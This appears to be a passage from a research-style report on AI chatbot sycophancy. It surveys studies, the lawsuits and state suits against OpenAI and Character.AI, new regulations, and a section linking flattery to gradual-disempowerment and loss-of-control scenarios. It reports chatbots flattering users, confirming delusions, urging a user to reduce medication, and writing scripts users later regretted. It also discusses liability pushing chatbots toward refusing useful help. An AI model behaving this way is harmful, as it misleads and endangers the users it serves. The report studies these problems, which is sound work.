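| GPT-5.2 | Safer than GPT-4o | City University of New York and King's College London |
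| GPT-5.6 Sol | Less encouragement of delusions and dependence | Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory |
| Newest Gemini, November 2026 | Missed Google's own target for a well-balanced system | Google |

The outside results support OpenAI's claim that its newer models are better than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was notorious for flattery, so a model can flatter much less than it did and still flatter too much. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found substantial levels of harmful behaviour even in updated models.

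A Stanford study points the other way. Two researchers took 50 well-known quirks of language models from earlier papers and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared from new models, after about 16 months on average. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users, according to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Both sets of findings may be right. Developers have worked hard on conversations with people in distress, and a model could become safer there while still agreeing with ordinary mistaken opinions.

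Researchers in Würzburg, Germany, wrote 192 questions in which someone described manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justified it and asked whether it was all right. The chatbots they tested objected in nine out of ten cases, but some agreed with users in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies. The models were at least a year old by November 2026, and each test stopped after one reply.

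In both Anthropic's results and the Würzburg test, sycophancy was more common on questions that often have no clearly correct answer. Competition probably also does the least to correct it on these questions. A programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, but someone told that their partner is to blame may never learn that the advice was poor. Automated graders may also be less reliable on such questions, which could explain part of the higher measured rate.

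Chatbots may be more sycophantic with ordinary users than in tests that start with no user history. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which earlier conversations made four of five models more agreeable, and a stored user profile had the greatest effect. This agrees with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' findings from invented users. A company that tests its models without memory and then sells them with it could report a real improvement that its customers only partly receive.

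### Companion apps

Companion apps have no comparable public record of sycophancy tests, so it is unclear whether they have followed the general assistants. There is reason to doubt it, because they have few business customers demanding accuracy and attachment is a large part of what they sell.

Replika is an early example of what can happen when a company charges for intimacy. In 2020 it ran on an OpenAI model, and Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Customers wanted more of the product, so the restraint came from its supplier, OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees thought supplying the app was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The companies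 eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

OpenAI itself later moved closer to that market. In October 2025 it was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults and said it would ask a new council of outside experts how such conversations might affect users. An MIT laboratory had found GPT-5 much better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, but the model still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

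## Whether courts and regulators correct the problem

When customers like a flattering chatbot, courts and regulators are the main outside check on the company that sells it. A company can verify ages, add warnings and refer people in crisis to a hotline, and still train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or release the version that brings the most people back. Those measures may save lives, but the company still has the same incentive to flatter every adult who is not visibly in crisis. To correct the problem, a lawsuit or rule therefore has to change what the developer optimizes for.

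### What plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the lawsuits rest on design defect, negligence or consumer deception. Under a design-defect claim, a maker can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it was careful. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses both common tests for a defective design. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. It fails the risk-utility test if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which plaintiffs usually try to show by describing a safer design the maker could reasonably have used.

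That alternative could be a chatbot trained with a different reward, so design defect is the theory that best fits an engagement-optimized chatbot. Florida proposes a less specific alternative, a chatbot without "the harm-causing features" and with more safety testing.

Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused. OpenAI's decision to release HH despite its testers' doubts might help show a breach.

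A deception claim concerns what the company told its customers. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The claim is easier to prove because the state does not have to trace an injury to a training reward, but the natural remedy is a more accurate advertisement. Deception law could still indirectly affect what a company optimizes for. OpenAI has promised not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent, and that promise could be deceptive if records showed that the company did optimize for it.

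To prove causation in an injury claim, plaintiffs must show that the chatbot's design produced the harmful reply and that the reply contributed to the injury. Dates rule out some explanations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on April 11, 2025, and the Florida State University shooting that features in Florida's suit took place on April 17. OpenAI released the HH update on April 24, so neither case can depend on it. The plaintiffs have to blame earlier versions, which employees also described as sycophantic, or a different fault.

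Statistics may not be enough to prove the second link. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that their account is more likely than not. If a flattering version multiplies the rate of some illness by R, and does so only by adding cases, the share of cases it caused is

(R − 1) / R.

In the hypothetical A/B test described earlier, flattery raised the rate of flagged users by a third. If those flags were all real illnesses, R would be 4/3 and the share attributable to flattery would be 25%. Three in four of the users who became ill would have done so anyway. None of them could win on the statistics alone, because the share passes 50% only when R exceeds 2. Chat logs can strengthen an individual case, for instance by showing that someone dropped a plan to see a doctor after the chatbot advised against it.

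Whether a product liability claim succeeds also depends on the type of injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a December ruling that dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. The harms with the strongest experimental evidence, such as users becoming more certain that they are in the right, would not meet that requirement. Deaths would, but they are much harder to attribute to a chatbot.

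### What Garcia decided

The first major ruling came in a case against Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him and failed to intervene. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. A judge deciding whether claims can proceed at that stage assumes that the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the death.

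Character.AI argued that it provided a service, which product liability law does not cover. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while the Mondaq article says that the question remained open. They probably disagree because the ruling was narrow. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the court accepted the product claims because they arose from the chatbot's design, such as its lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than from the ideas expressed in the chats.

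That distinction complicates a claim about flattery, because sycophancy consists of what the chatbot says, while an age check is separate from the conversation. A plaintiff could reply that the defect is the training reward that made flattery likely. The court in Garcia did not address that argument, so the ruling is a firmer precedent for suing over age checks than over training.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The court let the company assert that right on their behalf but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* describes this as a rejection of the free-speech defence, which overstates a ruling made so early in the case.

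In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and similar ones in Texas, Colorado and New York. They announced no payment but committed to new safety features for users under 18. The settlement ended the case before a court decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

Courts have drawn a similar line between design and content for social media. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. On June 9, 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). The companies had relied on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the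 content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

Section 230 is probably a weaker defence for chatbots than for social media, because the company's own model writes the replies. The free-speech defence may be stronger, because a jury would find it harder to separate flattery from a chatbot's text than endless scrolling from the posts.

### The cases against OpenAI

Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, ChatGPT did repeatedly direct him to help, but its other replies may still have undone the benefit.

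In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated the case with eleven others as proceeding No. 5431, which puts them before one judge but doesn't decide their merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four alleged that ChatGPT's conduct broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, a violation that would help establish negligence.

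The plaintiffs in this proceeding attack what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", so the court could rule on what OpenAI trained the model to optimize. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees that it is a service rather than a product, the product liability claims could fail without any ruling on how OpenAI trained the model, although negligence claims might survive.

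Plaintiffs are still bringing new cases. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the suits it filed in October to join the proceeding. On October 27 the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors. According to *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (Sen, 2026), OpenAI replied that the case involved an older version. In early November, Sen still described liability as a question for the courts.

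On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations because they supply training data and lead people to buy costlier subscriptions. In its main example, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough and told him that he needed a paid plan to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Those figures describe one man's conversations and do not show which training reward produced the chatbot's behavior.

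Florida's requests are narrower than its accusations. The state is asking for penalties, damages, warnings, an end to misleading claims, and parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. It also asks the court to ban the unlawful practices it describes, but it doesn't name any reward or launch metric that OpenAI would have to change.

On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction that comes closer to correcting the problem. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six requests, including an end to "conversation prolongation" that solicits further engagement. Such an order could stop the teasers at the end of a response, but OpenAI would still be able to choose between versions of ChatGPT by how often people return.

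Florida also wants independent approval before OpenAI develops new models. Reviewers could catch optimization for engagement if they examined rewards and A/B tests, but they could also approve a model after checking only its safety filters. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its recent pause in training its most capable models. That pause was over runaway agents, so it doesn't address flattery.

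Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and secondarily that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to increase engagement.

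Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states are demanding civil penalties, an end to misleading claims and, in some cases, deletion of minors' data. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that the states want OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates, particularly with young users, and to give up profits made from young people who were harmed. A judge who orders changes to how ChatGPT operates could restrict approval training, but could also require only stricter settings for teenagers.

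Texas has since sued OpenAI too. OpenAI told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with experts to improve its safeguards, and that states should adopt policies for the whole industry rather than one company (*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed in January 2026, alleges a kind of failure opposite to flattery. Passages unsealed in October describe a chatbot that insulted a user who was worried about their weight and recommended starvation. An engagement reward might still have contributed, since De Freitas and colleagues found that anger can keep people chatting. But better filters could prevent such replies without changing the reward. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour and notes that the company has restricted open-ended chats for minors (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).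 Bloomberg Government expects other states to copy the complaint (*Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026).

| Case | Latest reported status | Remedy obtained or sought | Does it reach the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Settled, January 2026 | Safety features for minors; other terms undisclosed | Not in the announced terms |
| Raine and others, No. 5431 | Coordinated, February 2026 | Liability for alleged design defects and negligence | Possibly, through "sycophantic design" |
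| Florida v. OpenAI | Injunction requested, September 2026 | Warnings, age limits, no prolonging of chats | Partly |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Filed, October 2026 | Penalties, accurate claims, changes for young users | Only if a judge orders it |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI | Pending, October 2026 | Liability for alleged harm to users, including children | Unclear |

### Proving what a company optimized for

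A plaintiff cannot tell from a harmful conversation which rewards the chatbot was trained on, and OpenAI can truthfully say that engagement was never ChatGPT's only goal. To show how much engagement mattered, the plaintiff would need the weights on the rewards, the A/B test results and the messages in which managers decided what to launch.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer agencies, lists questions that could uncover this evidence. They include whether a company has compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour affect retention, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages. The 42-state subpoena that Harvey described overlaps with some of these questions because it demands records on engagement and sycophancy.

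Meta's researchers published the engagement target for the company's character chatbots but did not report whether users came to harm, so that would still have to be proved. Lawyers have collected many alleged injuries from ChatGPT, but they have yet to show how much engagement shaped GPT-4o.

A plaintiff might avoid the argument about a single target by comparing two versions. If a company knew that one version was safer but released the other because more users came back to it, this would be strong evidence whatever the training objective was. The known facts about OpenAI's HH version don't establish this, because OpenAI had not measured the version's sycophancy before launch.

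### What the new laws require

Legislators can set duties without waiting for an injury. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the table describes its internet regulator's December 2025 draft.

| Rule | Warnings | Minors | Crisis response | Optimization target |
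|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclose the AI if a reasonable user could be misled | Break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content | Protocol for suicidal users | No |
| New York companion law | Notice at the start and every three hours | No separate duty | Protocol for suicidal users | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | No exploiting of age-related vulnerability | None | Partly, through a ban on harmful manipulation |
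| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI | None | None | No |
| China, 2025 draft | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | Minors' mode; guardian consent for emotional companionship | A human takes over | Yes, no designing for dependence |

California nearly adopted stricter rules. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validation or engagement ahead of safety. He said its broad limits might amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools.

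*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out that SB 243 lets injured users sue, so they don't have to wait for a regulator. They can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a company that makes the required disclosures and has a suicide protocol can comply while still optimizing its chatbot for daily use.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that work below a person's awareness. A system breaks the rule if such a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The rule applies whether the distortion is the objective or the effect. The European Commission recognized in its 2025 guidelines that a system may learn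 manipulation from human feedback without its developer intending it. Williams and colleagues produced something close to this with simulated users.

The rule applies only above a threshold of significant harm. Encouraging someone to stop essential medication could meet that threshold. The small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues measured probably would not, even if it affected millions of people. A regulator would also have to show that ordinary flattery is a manipulative technique and not just an overly polite style.

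China's draft rules barred providers from designing chatbots with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them dependent. The rules also required separate consent before a provider could train on users' conversations, which could restrict training on user approval even when the provider's goal is harmless. A provider can still say that its goal was usefulness and that dependence was a side effect, so enforcement would again depend on internal records.

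### What regulators have produced so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The questions cover what the chatbots are optimized for, but the inquiry can't change that unless the agency or a legislature acts on the answers. As far as is publicly known, the inquiry has only collected company records, and the FTC has not publicly found that any of the seven companies broke the law.

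Those records could still matter in court. Six days after the order on the Garcia settlement, a lawyer at her firm requested FTC files on AI-related harm to children. Law Street Media suggests that the firm was preparing for later cases, because such files could show that companies should have foreseen the harm.

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers from increasingly autonomous systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency has not said whether it found any violations. Italy fined Replika €5 million under privacy law, partly over inadequate age checks. That penalty also concerned who could use the product and how the company handled data, rather than what the company trained the chatbot to do.

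### How long correction takes

Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 gives a rough idea of how long such suits take. Dozens of states sued in October 2023 over harm to teenagers from Instagram and Facebook, and the settlement came 34 months later. At the same pace, the eight October suits against OpenAI would end in August 2029. They could go faster, because the states can reuse arguments from the Meta case, or slower, because nine or more state courts may disagree about what a chatbot is.

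OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it 21 months later, in February 2026, so an order against one model's behaviour could arrive after the model is gone. An order about rewards, launch tests or the use of retention data would carry over to the next model, but plaintiffs have requested those terms least clearly.

A financial penalty could also influence the next model if it exceeds the threshold in the two-firm game. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. Counting a hundred misleading advertisements would give a maximum of $1 million, a small sum for OpenAI, while counting a million users would give a maximum of $10 billion. Until courts settle how to count, a company will find it hard to weigh the possible penalty against the gain from another million daily users.

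### The cost of caution

Liability can also make chatbots too cautious, because people sue over harmful replies but rarely over help they did not get. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a sensitive health problem. If it answers, it helps 1,000 and harms five. If it refuses and recommends a doctor, it helps 100 and harms one. A company that pays only for the harms will prefer to refuse, although 900 fewer people get help and four fewer are harmed. Refusal may be right if the harms are deaths and the help is minor, but the company's legal costs do not reflect the value of the help.

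Restrictions can also harm some of the people the lawsuits aim to protect. Many users in OpenAI's survey said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations, and a ban on minors would remove whatever support some minors get from it. The ban on first-person language that Florida requested would change every conversation, including harmless ones. Refusals don't prevent flattery, since a chatbot can refuse to discuss medication and still praise a terrible business plan.

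Some remedies are more likely than others to survive a free-speech challenge. A rule requiring chatbots to disagree with particular beliefs would invite the objection that the government was choosing which opinions people hear. A limit on selecting models by how often users return would not single out any opinion, though companies might still argue that training is an editorial choice. Requiring companies to test for sycophancy and report which metrics they used to decide on a launch would let them keep control over how their chatbots word replies. It would also give courts some of the evidence they now have to subpoena.

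## What chatbots show about gradual loss of control

When courts are slow to correct a flattering chatbot, the delay harms some users, but people stay in control. If AI systems ran much of the economy and correction were just as slow, people might gradually lose control of those systems. Two well-known scenarios describe how this could happen, and chatbots provide evidence about some of the steps.

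### Two slow failures

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expected machine learning to widen the gap between what society can measure and what it wants. Machine learning is powerful at tasks like persuading Bob to vote for Alice, where someone can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. Christiano expected companies to pursue profit increasingly by manipulating customers, and police forces to raise people's sense of security by hiding their own failures. He doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious machine seizing power by surprise.

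For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it, and they would have to rely on trial and error aimed at some other measurable goal. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI systems replaced most workers, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its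 citizens. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose influence over these institutions. In the worse one, they can't afford food or land.

Gradual loss of control could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asks, so better methods of aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

Both scenarios concern the future, and critics dispute them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A forum post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, questions whether Christiano's first scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim that its objections are decisive.

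The two scenarios have a similar structure, which the table divides into six links.

| Link | Christiano | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An easily measured target | Profit, reported safety, reported satisfaction | Growth, efficiency, ideas that spread |
| Optimization exploits it | Trial and error finds ways to manipulate people | AI systems follow existing bad incentives more effectively |
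| The measure hides the harm | Reported crime falls while real crime may not | The economy grows while people's influence shrinks |
| People accept the result | Persuasive accounts of progress hide real problems | AI systems supply much of people's news, advice and company |
| Reversal becomes costly | States that hold back fall behind | Firms that keep people in charge lose to those that don't |
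| Collective correction fails | The problems outgrow human reasoning | Lost influence in the economy weakens politics and culture, and the reverse |

Evidence on the early links can't settle whether the whole chain will hold. If each of the six links had an independent 50% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance that all six hold would be 1.6%. Proof that the first three hold would raise it to 12.5%, with the last three still uncertain.

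### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how chatbots affect people's judgement, used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead her into thinking the site is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about, or draft a public comment that she submits although it misstates her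 position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. Deferring to an expert doesn't automatically count either.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. The team therefore mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, and confirming a delusion was severe. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

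| What the model looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User is vulnerable, for example in a crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| User is emotionally attached to the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
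| User relies on it for daily life | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| User treats it as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the Claude rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

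Some transcripts suggested that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had taken an action they seemed to regret, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. One later wrote, "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message seldom return to the same chat to say so.

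Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly through sycophancy, by endorsing ideas they brought to it. It distorted their actions by writing complete scripts for messages and decisions when they asked for them. Anthropic stresses that users usually gave up their own judgement voluntarily, so a less sycophantic model would only partly solve the problem.

The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share fell below average once users showed signs of having acted against their values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

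These are correlations. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study also found that moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. The models may have become worse, or users may have started to confide in them more. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes for users to report, which would give these conversations a larger share of the ratings.

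### What a model can and can't classify

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales in the table, making 350 ratings in all. The model's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because each scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating for every conversation that wasn't severe.

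Rare cases are the hardest to count. If the model wrongly rated 4 in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, these errors would make up about half of the severe cases it reported. A check on 50 conversations is too small to reliably detect such a rare error. In a separate test, the small model that did the first screening made errors in the other direction, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for potential distortion.

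The person's ratings can't settle every disagreement, because readers may differ on what counts as an inauthentic value judgement. The classifier was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, so it may have missed faults that they share. It processed each conversation separately, so it could not tell whether a user who asked for one script in December had asked for fifty since the summer. The team had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing whether the classifier could detect signs that a distortion had actually happened, and none for value judgements. The low ratings of conversations in which users seemed to have adopted values that weren't theirs are therefore the least reliable part of the study.

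The broad comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates, but classifier errors could explain the whole gap between relationships and software only if the classifier were far less accurate on personal topics than on technical ones.

### From the target to the hidden harm

Chatbots provide strong evidence for the first link. Meta trained an assistant on heart reactions. OpenAI used thumbs ratings, and its managers later set a target for daily users. But companies pursued measurable targets long before AI, so this alone gives little reason to expect the later links.

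There is also good evidence that optimization exploits such targets, although the effects in real products have often been modest. Meta's needless goodbyes and the GPT-4o update are the clearest public cases. But an experiment in the Claude study shows that optimization does not always have this effect. The team wrote 360 prompts intended to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select the highest-scoring answer. The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the reward model was given more answers to select from.

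That reward model scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, which may be why it did not favour disempowering replies as strongly as raw thumbs ratings would suggest. It did not discourage them either, so a company that relied on it would keep whatever problem the starting model had. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, but the result is a reason not to assume that exploitation is automatic.

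The thumbs ratings give fairly strong evidence for the third link, at least for false beliefs. A user who believes a chatbot's confirmation of a conspiracy has no reason to give it a thumbs down. Anderson and colleagues also point out that companies' single-session tests miss harm that builds up over weeks, and that their measures of individual satisfaction miss effects on other people, such as a spouse whom the chatbot has called a narcissist. In one case they cite, a user asked the chatbot for a sanity check and admitted to growing stress, but the chatbot carried on with the same story.

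In the Claude study, however, Sharma and colleagues could still find signs of harm that the score did not reflect, by having Claude models classify the same rated conversations for potential distortion. In Christiano's scenario, people lose the ability to do this because the systems have become too complicated. Today's chatbots do not show that this will happen.

### From acceptance to failed correction

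There is moderate evidence that individual users come to accept the result. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described flattering advice as objective. In the Claude conversations, users who asked for moral verdicts rarely pushed back against them. But the scenarios also require AI systems to shape what people believe about AI's effects on society, which is a broader influence than persuading a man that his sister is to blame for a quarrel.

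In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues come closer to the case of chatbots. They expect AI companions to spread because they offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and they expect AI systems to find psychological weaknesses faster than A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have. Societies slowly learned to be wary of spam and online radicalization, but they may have less time to learn to be wary of a convincing digital partner. GPT-4o provides some support for this concern, since its flattery reached hundreds of millions of people before there was much research on how to protect them. But users immediately recognized and mocked the crudest version, so some of that wariness already existed.

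Evidence of harmful dependence is weaker still. Severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations, including some in which people asked whether to shower or eat first. Because this is a share of conversations, a few very heavy users could account for many of the cases. The figure also describes personal dependence, whereas the loss-of-control scenarios mainly concern companies and governments that can no longer work without AI. A user's distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show that a hospital or a tax office would find it hard to give one up.

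Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might connect. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI assistants will compete with people working alone. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, and their members have handed their judgement over to the assistant, important work could drift from human values while people still officially do it. This is a hypothesis about workplaces, but the study's strongest signs of disempowerment came from people's private lives.

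The last link, that collective correction fails, has the least support. OpenAI withdrew the worst update, later models flatter users less on several tests, and courts are hearing the complaints. The corrections have been incomplete, since the remedies plaintiffs seek mostly would not change the training target. But slow and partial correction is common with new products, and many eventually became safer.

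Successful correction is not strong evidence against the scenarios either. Christiano expects people to fix such problems at first, so an early success fits both his account and a more optimistic one. A better test would be whether each correction takes more time or resources as the systems improve. The chatbot record since the GPT-4o update covers less than two years, which is too short to show a trend.

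### Where the comparison breaks down

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, with no single system or event behind it. A flattering chatbot such as GPT-4o could therefore be one small part of it, even though GPT-4o never tried to gain power.

Even so, the systems in the scenarios can do much more than the chatbots in these studies. Christiano's scenario concerns systems that can plan and act across a whole society, and a forum summary of the debate over his post includes the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. GPT-4o mostly wrote replies, and people decided what to do with them.

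A more serious difference is that OpenAI could withdraw the update within about a day. The company controlled the servers, had an older version ready and lost little by returning to it. In the scenarios, people can't reverse the change because some of these conditions no longer hold. For example, a company that had built its accounting and customer service around a model couldn't simply go back to last month's version.

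GPT-4o later became a small case of resistance to reversal. After GPT-5 replaced it, users' protests led OpenAI to bring it back, and it stayed available for another six months. The resistance came from people attached to the model, which did not need to plan or do anything to cause it.

Sharma and colleagues describe a group of Claude users who kept memory files, shared journals and plans for moving a chatbot's personality to another service, so that the personality would survive the end of a session. One wrote, "I must save him". Users like these could make a harmful model harder to withdraw, especially if a company feared losing them as customers.

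But the protest also shows people using their influence successfully. Customers told a company what they wanted and it changed course, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as one of the ways people keep the economy aligned with their interests. Some users may simply have preferred how GPT-4o wrote. And although users' attachment to the model delayed its retirement, OpenAI did eventually retire it.

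A third difference is that most use is practical. Software development appeared in about 40% of the Claude conversations, while relationships and lifestyle appeared in fewer than 8%. This limits the total harm flattery can do, but it is less reassuring about the economic half of *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people lose influence because AI systems do useful work well. A chatbot that writes excellent code and never flatters anyone could contribute more to that outcome than GPT-4o did. Flattery is therefore mainly evidence about the cultural half of the scenario.

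The business model is another reason for caution about the comparison. A company that optimizes for engagement still needs people, because it earns money from their subscriptions or from advertisers who want to reach them. In the gradual loss of control scenario, institutions stop needing people at all. Engagement-optimized chatbots show how a company can serve its customers badly while it still depends on them, but not what it would do if that dependence ended.

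### Why flattery says little about scheming

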